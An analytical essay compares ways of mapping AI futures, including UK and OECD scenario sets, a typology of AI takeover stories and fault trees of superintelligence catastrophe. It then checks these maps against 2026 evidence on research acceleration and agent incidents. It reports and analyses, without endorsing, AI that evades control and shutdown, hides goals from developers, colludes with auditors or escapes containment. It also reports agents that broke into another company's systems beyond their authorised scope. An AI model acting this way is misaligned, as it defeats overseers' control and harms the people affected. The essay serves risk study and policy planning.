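| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Open Frontier |
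|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Constraints slow progress, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and open models are far behind | Many compete at the frontier, and open models are about as capable as closed ones | 5 |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and less severe | 2 |
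| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is everywhere in the economy and has a lot of autonomy | 3 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles | 3 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards | 2 |

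The story starts with the last row. Export controls and conflict in East Asia make computing power scarce, and AI progress slows after 2028. Businesses can't get enough computing power to run the best closed models, so they turn to open ones, which need less. Investors lower their valuations of the leading developers, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030, American, European and Chinese companies all compete on price, but China sets the standards in most regions.

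The same openness causes the security problems. More people can inspect the models, but anyone can remove their safeguards, and laboratories with less money do less safety research. Criminals and governments automate cyberattacks that last for weeks. Occasionally an operator loses control of an AI system, which then gathers resources and avoids being shut down. Some businesses are reluctant to adopt AI because of these risks, which partly explains the middling adoption score. Technology and finance companies lay off junior staff, while health and education see little unemployment.

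The six scores don't determine this causal order. The office's own notes on how the uncertainties relate suggest that low cooperation tends to go with higher capability, because countries race each other. In Open Frontier, conflict instead slows progress by cutting off the supply of chips. Both are believable, and another writer could have started from the same scores and attributed the slowdown to a lack of training data.

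In Open Frontier, the British office leaves out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, as CFG did. CFG said that combination was possible, but the British office doesn't say whether it rejected the combination or never considered it.

### Three trajectories and five scenarios

The three trajectories in the 2026 set, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, correspond to capability scores of 1, 3 and 5.

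| 2026 scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

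Even in Slow Burn, a scenario with slow AI progress, AI systems write nearly all code by 2030 and outperform experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, but they are poor at producing new ideas and occasionally need human help. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems discourage companies from giving AI much autonomy, so it adds little to economic growth.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of the work of someone with a remote job, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Companies mostly use AI to produce more with the staff they have. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s.

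In Transformation Economy, two American companies have nearly the whole market, and most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels. People then spend less, which cancels almost all the expected growth, and much of the profit goes abroad.

This pair is probably the most useful part of the set, because it shows that the same technology could have very different effects on jobs. But the two scenarios differ on all five other scores, so a reader can't tell how much of the unemployment comes from the concentrated market and how much from faster adoption. An analyst who had all the combinations could compare ones that differ in only one value.

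Take-Off is the most extreme scenario. Automated AI research sets off a rapid cycle of improvement, and from 2029 the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems. Allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. The leading AI has picked up hidden goals during training and now controls critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

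Take-Off combines very low security with high adoption, which goes against another tendency the office describes, that people give less autonomy to AI they consider insecure. In the scenario, this happens because the system hides its goals well, its developers' fixes appear to work, and officials dismiss the remaining warnings for fear of losing the race. A scenario that goes against expectations needs this kind of explanation, which also gives readers specific warning signs to watch for.

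### What changed between the two sets

The sixth uncertainty came from peer reviewers' comments. Giving labour displacement its own axis allowed for a future like Augmented Growth, in which people use AI heavily but most keep their jobs. The office also moved constraints on computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis, because they affect capability more directly.

Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. The office added it to balance risks and opportunities, though in 2023 it had refused to include a largely favourable scenario. Augmented Growth scores 5 for global cooperation, while no scenario in the earlier set scored above 3.

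To make room, the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and renamed the result Take-Off. It says the two overlapped, and both did have very high capability and low cooperation, but they differed widely on everything else. Unpredictable Advanced AI had open access, poor safety and little use, while the other had controlled access, good safety and heavy use. Take-Off keeps the dangerous AI from the first and most of the setting from the second.

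The merger removed two possibilities. One is that an open-source group suddenly overtakes the big companies, since progress slows in the only open scenario left. The other, which had a scenario in the 2023 set, is that AI becomes very capable but few people use it. The office acknowledges that its scenarios now generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, and that restricted access or legal and cultural barriers could prevent this.

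The other three scenarios changed less. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the office no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier. The office lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown, and added more of the economic benefits of open models. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and the office raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because AI would be unlikely to displace so many workers unless most firms used it.

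The annex that lists these changes omits Transformation Economy's drop from 4 to 3 for capability and from 5 to 4 for safety, although new definitions of the scales may account for this. It also gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

Expectations about which parameter values go together also changed, in one case without a new reason. In 2023, experts matched lower capability with less safety because misuse could still grow, especially if there were many weaker systems that were hard to regulate. The 2026 edition matches lower capability with higher security, but gives almost the same explanation, even though it supports the opposite conclusion. The office also used to associate high use with controlled access because big companies are good at getting people to adopt technology. It now thinks accessible open models would probably lead to broader adoption, though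 a few big companies could achieve it too. A 2023 rule excluding combinations of open access and high use would have needed revising by 2026.

The office's 2023 report kept some "wildcards" outside its main set, meaning radical outcomes that were possible but unlikely by 2030. One was an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. Take-Off brings the same cycle of self-improvement into the main set, though it stops slightly short of that outcome. The wildcards were a good way to keep unlikely futures visible, and the office could have treated some of its 19 rejected combinations the same way.

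### What a small selection can miss

Of the five 2023 scenarios, the two with open access score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three with controlled access score 4 or 5. A department that tested a policy against this set could easily conclude that closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous, only because the office had left out the other combinations. Take-Off supplies one of them, with AI that is tightly controlled and very unsafe, but neither set has a scenario with open access and good safety.

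If the office had published its eliminations, readers would know whether that gap reflects a judgement about AI or only the choice of scenarios, and they could dispute any such judgement. For example, experts in 2023 might have rejected combinations in which AI is both open and safe because safeguards are easy to remove from open models. A researcher who later found a safeguard that was hard to remove would then know which combinations to restore.

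Even so, a policy team has good reasons to work with a small selection. A workshop can test a plan against five scenarios in a day or two, but not against 13, let alone 32. If the scenarios contrast, a weak plan is more likely to fail in at least one of them. Selecting a few scenarios also claims less than ruling out the rest. If it turns out that open models can be safe, a rule that excluded that future would be wrong, while a selection that left it out would only be incomplete.

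The office also says that the real future will include elements of each scenario and could move from one to another, whereas only one configuration in a morphological field can describe the world in 2030. This looser approach lets a department combine the open models from Open Frontier with the good security from Augmented Growth and ask what would happen. But the department has to think of that combination itself and decide without the experts' help whether the two could exist together.

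The office could have published the judgements and kept all of these advantages. The 2023 experts had only 40 pairs to consider, and the 2026 axes would produce 60 if the office again used only the extremes. A table of that size fits on one page, with the reasons for each exclusion in an annex. Policymakers could ignore the table and read the five stories, while a team working on open models could look up the pair it cared about.

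## What do two-axis grids, typologies and trees do differently?

A table of pairs could show a policy team whether open models and good security can exist in the same future, but not how likely that future is or what would have to happen first. Other methods use many of the same parameters for different purposes. A two-axis grid gives people four futures to discuss in a meeting, a typology sorts futures that people have already described, and a tree shows the steps that lead to an outcome.

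### A grid for a meeting of governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a meeting on AI governance in October 2024. The OECD (2024) reports that business groups, trade unions and several non-member countries joined the day-and-a-half discussion. It was built around four scenarios, and the OECD (2025) later said that scenarios from its expert group on AI futures had been a key input.

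The OECD based the four scenarios on two goals that global governance can pursue to different degrees.

| | Inclusion and access achieved | Inclusion and access not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and responsibility achieved | Ideal: trustworthy AI that benefits everyone | Suboptimal: safety at the expense of access |
| Safety and responsibility not achieved | Suboptimal: access at the expense of safety | Worst case |

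A grid makes it obvious when a combination has been left out. Both British sets lack a future in which AI is widely available and also safe. The grid's ideal cell resembles that future, although "access" in the grid means more than open weights.

The drawback is that the axes leave out takeoff speed, the number of leading developers and whether anyone publishes model weights, so anyone who turns a cell into a story has to assume something about each. In the cell with wide access and poor safety, for example, criminals are probably the main worry if hundreds of developers publish their models, and governments might restrict publication. If two companies sell cheap access to everyone, a single flaw could affect the whole world, and governments might inspect those companies instead. Both stories fit the cell, but participants see only the one the writer chose.

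The earlier example with 48 surviving configurations shows how much a grid can leave out. Suppose the safety axis is solved or unsolved alignment, and the access axis is open or closed weights. Each of the two cells with closed weights then contains 16 configurations, and each of the two with open weights contains eight. Writing one story per cell describes four configurations and leaves out the other 44, although nobody has judged them impossible or even unlikely.

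The OECD tried to make up for this by asking participants to discuss competitive markets and shifts in global power in every scenario. It describes its method as "guided by, but not limited to" the grid. The discussions would have raised the number of developers, but participants could not compare a concentrated market with a competitive one in the same cell, because each cell had only one story.

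The two suboptimal cells are also based on an assumed trade-off between safety and access, which a team drafting rules for open models would want to question. Four contrasting futures are probably enough for a short meeting of people with very different backgrounds, and a grid is a good choice if its two axes are the questions they most need to discuss.

### Nine abilities and one main axis

The OECD's next set of scenarios, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), is about capability. It scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. This gives 5⁹, or 1,953,125, configurations.

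They don't try to sort through these. In their four main scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The abilities improve at roughly their current rates relative to one another in all four, so the scenarios vary along a single axis, pace, unlike those of the Government Office for Science.

Hobbs and colleagues then add two variants to each scenario, in which some abilities depart from the trend. The table shows three of the variants and five of the nine abilities. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and correct one's own reasoning.

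| | Language | Problem solving | Metacognition | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant: AI as a Narrow Tool | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant: Simple AI Agents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant: Simple Robots | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In AI as a Narrow Tool, systems get better at problems such as coding and mathematics but lose track of longer tasks. In Simple AI Agents, they can keep track of simple computer tasks but still struggle with new problems. Each variant changes only one score, so readers can see what that ability contributes. They can't do this with the British pair, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

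A member of the OECD's expert group had suggested something similar in June 2024. According to the OECD's (2024) meeting summary, the member wanted to explore "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and other things stay the same. For example, language models might improve a great deal but still make things up.

The scores are fairly coarse. In Progress Slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than one level, so they have the same scores as in Progress Stalls. Hobbs and colleagues draw on expert interviews, trend extrapolation and other foresight methods, but they don't describe checking whether each pair of scores is compatible. They also don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, because they think the evidence is too weak to discount any of them.

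All nine parameters describe what AI can do. Regulation, ownership and public opinion appear only as influences on the pace of progress, and Hobbs and colleagues refer readers to the OECD's 2024 work for more on them. The OECD therefore has four governance futures defined without a level of capability, and four capability futures defined without a form of governance. A consistency table for the two sets would have only 16 cells. Filling it in would mean asking, for example, whether governments could achieve both safety and broad access if progress accelerated and left them little time to agree.

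### A typology of AI takeovers

A typology starts from existing stories and identifies the features that distinguish them. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) did this for seven well-known accounts of AI takeover, by which they mean that AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future.

They found that three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems' goals go wrong. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards the wrong objective, such as maximum production, and it learns that objective. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

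If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations.

| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump, outer misalignment | Brain-in-a-box, first version | Flash Economy |
| Sudden jump, inner misalignment | Brain-in-a-box, second version | None |
| Gradual progress, outer misalignment | Soft Takeoff, first version | What Failure Looks Like 1; Another Alignment Failure Story; Production Web |
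| Gradual progress, inner misalignment | Soft Takeoff, second version | What Failure Looks Like 2 |

In the brain-in-a-box scenarios, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Soft Takeoff, many systems spread through the economy before one of them buys enough computing power to pull ahead of the rest. In Flash Economy, several systems become superintelligent within months, divide up the world's industries and eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

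None of the seven stories combines a sudden jump, many systems and inner misalignment. But several companies could copy the same breakthrough within a few months, and the same training method could give all their systems a goal that nobody intended. This would differ from Flash Economy only in where the goals come from, and from What Failure Looks Like 2 only in speed. Nobody has given a reason why it couldn't happen. The empty cell means only that the seven stories leave this future out, whereas a cross in a consistency table should mean that someone considered it and rejected it.

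Another cell contains three stories, which differ in how far the training objective is from what people want. In What Failure Looks Like 1, AI systems pursue fairly sensible targets, such as fewer reported crimes. In Another Alignment Failure Story, they try to make the world look good to human judges, and a factory might collude with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In Production Web, they simply maximise output.

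Clarke and Martin argue that the cruder the objective, the sooner people lose control, but the more likely smaller accidents are to warn them first. They think there might be an even chance that the systems in the first story would leave some humans alone, while in Production Web the only likely outcome is extinction. A yes-or-no parameter for alignment would hide these differences in timing, warning and outcome.

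The typology also leaves out a lot. All seven stories involve very capable AI systems that make and carry out long-term plans, and none of the three main variables covers governance or open weights. Clarke and Martin cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to brain-in-a-box and the two What Failure Looks Like scenarios. Respondents gave war and misuse, which aren't takeovers, about a quarter on average.

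A government preparing for AI in general would need a broader map. The typology is more useful to people who disagree about AI takeover, because it can show that one is picturing a sudden jump by a single system and the other a gradual loss of control to many systems.

### Steps to a catastrophe

Reliability engineers use trees to study accidents. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, an event tree starts with a problem, such as a nuclear power station losing electricity, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

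Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for one type of disaster, which happens in five steps:

1. People build an AI system that can improve itself.
2. It creates a succession of more intelligent systems.
3. One or more of these become superintelligent.
4. They gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
5. They use it to cause a global catastrophe.

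Barrett and Baum don't give probabilities, but suppose for illustration that each step has an even chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of all five is then 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. It rises to 6 percent once somebody has built the first system, and to 25 percent once superintelligence exists. An official could update the estimate this way as events unfold, but not with a configuration that lists only the final state of the world.

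In the fault tree, the catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone builds the first system, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from causing harm. An AND gate joins these conditions, so preventing any one would prevent this catastrophe. An OR gate means that one cause is enough. For example, the first system could have an entirely new design or imitate a human brain.

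It isn't always clear whether a gate should be AND or OR. Developers could try to make an AI system's goals safe before it starts improving itself, during the process, or both. If one success is enough, the goals become unsafe only if both attempts fail (an AND gate), but if both attempts have to succeed, either failure makes them unsafe (an OR gate). If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the overall risk is 9 percent with the AND gate and 51 percent with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum label this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility its own probability. An analyst who considered them equally likely would put the risk at 30 percent.

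Gates are easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if a superintelligence escapes its restrictions. They then rephrase this to say that a takeoff happens *and* the resulting superintelligence isn't contained. If each failure had an independent 50 percent chance, the overall chance of failure would be 75 percent in the first version and 25 percent in the second. The second makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained can't dominate the world.

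Gates alone don't show which failure comes first. Barrett and Baum add some order by separating failures before takeoff from failures during it. They also note that if people build a self-improving system earlier, its takeoff may be slower because computers are less powerful, but researchers will have had less time to design safe goals. An event tree could have one branch for an early system and another for a late one, with different probabilities on each. A consistency table could show only that an early system is compatible with both slow and fast takeoff, and with both safe and unsafe goals.

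### When one consistent future is fifty times likelier

Takeoff and alignment alone show how much a consistency table can leave out. In the earlier example, all four combinations of their values were consistent. Suppose that slow takeoff has an 80 percent chance, and that researchers solve alignment in half of those futures. In a fast takeoff they have much less time, so their chance of solving it is only 4 percent. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

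| Takeoff | Chance of this takeoff | Chance of solving alignment, given this takeoff | Takeoff happens and alignment is solved | Takeoff happens and alignment is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Fast | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 19.2% |

A slow takeoff with alignment solved is 50 times as likely as a fast takeoff with alignment solved, because a slow takeoff is four times as likely as a fast one and alignment is 12.5 times as likely to be solved if takeoff is slow. A consistency table would list both combinations only as possible.

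Separate estimates for each parameter wouldn't reveal the difference either. The overall chance of solving alignment is 40.8 percent, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 20 percent. Multiplying them gives about an 8 percent chance of both, which is ten times too high, because multiplying is only valid if alignment is equally likely to be solved at either speed.

The number of AI systems can matter in the same way. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, supposes that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, ten systems give a 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned, and it is nearly certain that at least one isn't. But if all ten developers use the same training method, their systems might succeed or fail together, in which case the chance of having an aligned one would stay at 10 percent. To assign probabilities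 to a tree, an analyst has to decide how closely the systems' chances are linked.

### How many judgements a tree needs

Supplying these extra details takes a lot of work. In the earlier field of 72 configurations, an analyst could begin with one probability for takeoff speed, since the chance of slow takeoff determines the chance of fast takeoff. The analyst would then need two probabilities for the number of developers at each takeoff speed, or four in total. Alignment would require six, weights 12 and governance 48, because the probabilities for each parameter must cover every combination of the earlier parameters' values. The total is 71 probabilities, compared with 57 judgements for the consistency table.

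The gap widens quickly as the number of parameters grows. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters have 144 pairs of values, but a full tree would need 511 probabilities. The Kilian map's 14 parameters have 981 pairs, and a full tree would need over 15 million probabilities. A tree's questions are also harder to answer. It is easier to say whether an international cap could coexist with closed weights than to estimate how likely a cap is after a fast takeoff, with a few leading developers, unsolved alignment and closed weights.

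Adding interventions to a tree increases the number of relationships to estimate. Barrett and Baum consider one policy, encouraging research into AI safety. Their tree has three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two periods when the failure could happen. The policy could have a different effect in each case, so there are 30 relationships to estimate.

Checking consistency first would reduce the work, because 48 of the 72 configurations remained in the example and the tree would need at most 47 probabilities. The analyst could also draw a causal graph, which links each parameter only to those that affect it directly. Suppose takeoff affects the number of developers and the chance of solving alignment. The number of developers affects whether weights are open, and governance depends on both the number of developers and whether weights are open. The graph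 needs 22 probabilities, some of which the exclusion rules would set to zero.

But this graph assumes that, for a given number of developers and openness of weights, governments would be equally likely to agree on a cap whether or not anyone had solved alignment. That seems doubtful, because unsolved alignment is a strong reason to want a cap. Adding the missing link raises the total to 34. Leaving links out of a graph saves work, but each omission needs a reason, just as each cross in a consistency table does.

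A tree or causal graph is therefore most useful when someone wants to prevent a specific outcome and there is enough evidence to estimate at least the main steps. In 2024 the OECD planned an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probability of future AI benefits and risks, comparing AI experts with people who had a strong forecasting record. Separate forecasts like these could provide a tree's first probability, but the later branches would need forecasts conditional on the earlier steps.

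## Have events stayed inside the maps?

Forecasters can score a probability once they know the outcome. A map without probabilities gives them less to score, but events can still contradict it if a combination occurs that analysts removed because it seemed impossible or implausible. By removing it, they predicted that it wouldn't occur. They don't predict that every scenario they keep will occur, so they aren't wrong if one never does.

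The CFG map is the easiest to test because it has published rules and thresholds. Kilian and colleagues excluded almost nothing, so almost no event could contradict their map. The Government Office for Science rejected 19 combinations in 2023 but didn't publish which ones, and its scenarios describe 2030.

### The nine parameters in late 2026

Most of the new evidence concerns the speed of AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examines how much faster Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

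The verdicts below are not CFG's. They are an independent judgement, which applies CFG's thresholds to the evidence available in early November 2026.

| Parameter | Threshold in brief | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Reliable at routine tasks of more than five steps | OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Unclear |
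| Automated AI research | Agents could make all AI research three times faster | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Probably not met |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards can prevent catastrophic misuse | No known misuse has killed a million people, but this doesn't show that safeguards would stop an attempt | Unclear |
| Scalable alignment | Somebody knows a method that works beyond human judgement | Leading developers still say they need time or research to keep AI under control | Not met |
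| Narrow US lead over China | Less than a year | Companies keep some of their best models private | Unclear |
| Clear front-runner | At least a year ahead | The same difficulty applies | Unclear |
| Powerful open-weight models | A public model trained with over 10^27 operations | The threshold is close to CFG's projection for the largest training run of 2025 | Unclear |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments run big projects to gain a decisive advantage | The answer depends on which programmes count, and some could be secret | Unclear |
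| Multilateral safety agreement | Binding limits on at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China | The US government encourages companies to police themselves | Not met |

The verdict on useful agents depends on what "reliably" means. CFG also requires roughly human-level results on benchmarks such as GAIA and WebArena, which test agents on tasks with several steps. OpenAI's tasks are longer and more specialised than routine office work, so agents that complete only half of them might still handle a six-step form without trouble. But their success rate varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users, and agents that uneven could also fail at some ordinary jobs.

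Anyone's lead is difficult to measure from the outside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), between July and October Anthropic finished training three models that it has not released. A comparison of public models would miss these and any that other developers are keeping private.

Faster progress also makes "a year ahead" ambiguous. Suppose a rival's best model matches what Anthropic had a year ago. The gap is one year by the calendar, but if Anthropic has since doubled its pace, it is two years of progress at the old pace. On the other hand, a gap that used to take a year to close might now take six months. CFG's definition doesn't specify which measure to use, and the choice could change the verdict on both the front-runner and the American lead.

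CFG assumed that the largest training run, which used 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 2024, would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year. That puts the largest run of 2025 at about 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^27 operations, just above the threshold. If those projections are right, an open-weight developer a year behind the frontier would cross it around the end of 2026. Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not know exactly when this happens.

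The multilateral agreement parameter is much easier to judge. CFG's definition requires the United States to accept binding limits, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Even if all these companies slowed down, this parameter would still be "no" because the slowdown would be voluntary, so the map could not distinguish it from an unrestrained race between companies.

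### How close is AI research to tripling in speed?

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

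METR's estimate varies with how it does the analysis. Alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. CFG's threshold is therefore at the upper edge of what METR considers plausible.

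CFG's measure is how much faster AI could make the whole research process, while METR's is how much faster the resulting models improve, whatever the cause. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, that is 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI.

The figure may also be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look fast by comparison.

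The estimate may also be too low, because AI was already helping researchers before October 2025 and METR's baseline includes that help. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times by March 2025. If AI had also made research as a whole 1.3 times faster, which is a generous assumption, and then caused all the later acceleration, the total speed-up would be 1.9 × 1.3, or about 2.5. The top of METR's confidence interval would rise to 3.6, above CFG's threshold.

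CFG also counts what agents could do, even if nobody uses them that way. Anthropic only finished training its newest internal model in September or October, so that model can't have contributed much to the past year's progress. But it might be capable of a larger speed-up than METR measured.

Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people find it hard to judge these effects accurately. METR's own staff, who may have had research on this difficulty in mind, gave the lowest estimates of any group in its May survey.

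Even if the figure of 12 for individuals were accurate, it would not mean that research was 12 times faster, because people who write code much more quickly still have to wait for experiments to finish. If agents instantly did 46 percent of all the work, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Tripling the pace would require cutting the original time by two-thirds. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall speed-up and says that people remain central to its research.

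Anthropic's statements also suggest a speed-up from AI closer to twofold than threefold. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain, calling it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

The thresholds Anthropic set for its own safety policy can confuse the issue, because crossing them doesn't mean that AI could triple the pace of research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an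 early warning threshold.

The best verdict is "probably not met", but it is not secure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

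### The present is in a combination CFG removed

If the verdicts on automated research, alignment and the multilateral agreement are right, 2^6 = 64 configurations might describe the present, because the other six parameters could each take either value. CFG excludes all 64 under its rule that alignment can't be unsolved when research isn't automated.

If AI could already triple the pace of research, 36 of the 64 equivalent configurations would still be on the map. So whether the map includes the present depends on a measurement that outsiders can't fully check.

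The world was already in this position when CFG wrote the rule. In April 2025, nobody had automated AI research to this extent or found a scalable alignment method, so all five of CFG's scenarios begin in a combination that the rule excludes. The only reasonable interpretation is that the rules apply to where a future ends up, not to every stage along the way. CFG's scenarios end between 2029 and 2032, so it is too early to say whether the rule has failed.

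CFG bases the rule on the claim that misalignment matters less while AI is less capable, which can already be checked against events. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several hacking incidents. In the best-known case, during an evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These incidents changed what companies did. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September, and growth sped up significantly after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident. Amodei's call for a slowdown also followed the incidents. Misalignment already meets CFG's test of decision relevance, which covers changes in safety research priorities.

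CFG could reply that it only called alignment a "less critical concern" without automated research, and a break-in at one company is far less serious than losing control of a superintelligence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The incidents also happened when AI was already speeding up research considerably, which fits the idea that misalignment becomes more dangerous as capability grows.

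It is also unclear whether preventing these incidents required a scalable alignment method. CFG's parameter concerns AI so capable that people can no longer judge its work, whereas people could recognise a break-in as wrong. Such a method would presumably help with today's systems too, but stronger restrictions on the agents might have prevented the break-in without one. CFG has no parameter for whether developers can keep current agents within their instructions.

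The incidents therefore support including misalignment as a possibility in futures without automated research, though they don't show that it is as dangerous there as in futures with it. An official who used CFG's rule to choose which futures to prepare for would have ignored a problem that companies had to deal with in 2026.

### Has state rivalry come first?

CFG also ruled out futures in which the United States and China are in an escalating rivalry but research has not been automated. If both governments have already launched projects that meet CFG's definition of that rivalry, it has started before automated research.

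Each government's project must be large, for example an investment of over $10 billion or a nationalisation, and the government's motive must be to gain a decisive advantage before the other country does. Private investment in data centres doesn't count, however large.

Motive is harder to establish. A government might spend more than $10 billion on chip factories to create jobs, secure supplies for its car industry and stay ahead in AI. If such subsidies count, both governments may have met the definition before CFG wrote the rule. The definition is much harder to meet if it covers only projects aimed mainly at a decisive advantage. American policy offers some support for this stricter reading, since it encourages AI companies to police themselves, which is very different from nationalising them.

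Secrecy makes it almost impossible to rule out that the threshold has been met. In the online version of the Centre for Future Generations' Arms Race, the American project begins in the second half of 2026 with only 200 people aware of it, and officials and company leaders deny that it exists. With no public announcement, observers would probably conclude that the threshold had not been met.

Even a clear "yes" would not settle the question of end states, because the world could pass through the excluded combination and then leave it, as it does in Arms Race. Evidence that rivalry came first would weaken CFG's view that governments wouldn't race without automated research. But events would contradict the rule itself only if the rivalry continued until the end of the period and automated research never arrived.

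### What can count against a map

Several of CFG's storylines already differ from events. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but METR found at that time that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In Diplomacy, the AI agent Nova escapes in late 2027, and no major company publicly advocates a pause in AI development until February 2029. In reality, agents had caused security incidents by September 2026, and Amodei had called for a slowdown, though not a complete halt.

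These differences don't refute the map, because CFG presented the stories as possibilities and progress could still level off in 2027 for the reasons it gave. A planner who uses Plateau now should change the dates and ask whether a shortage of training data is still a plausible cause.

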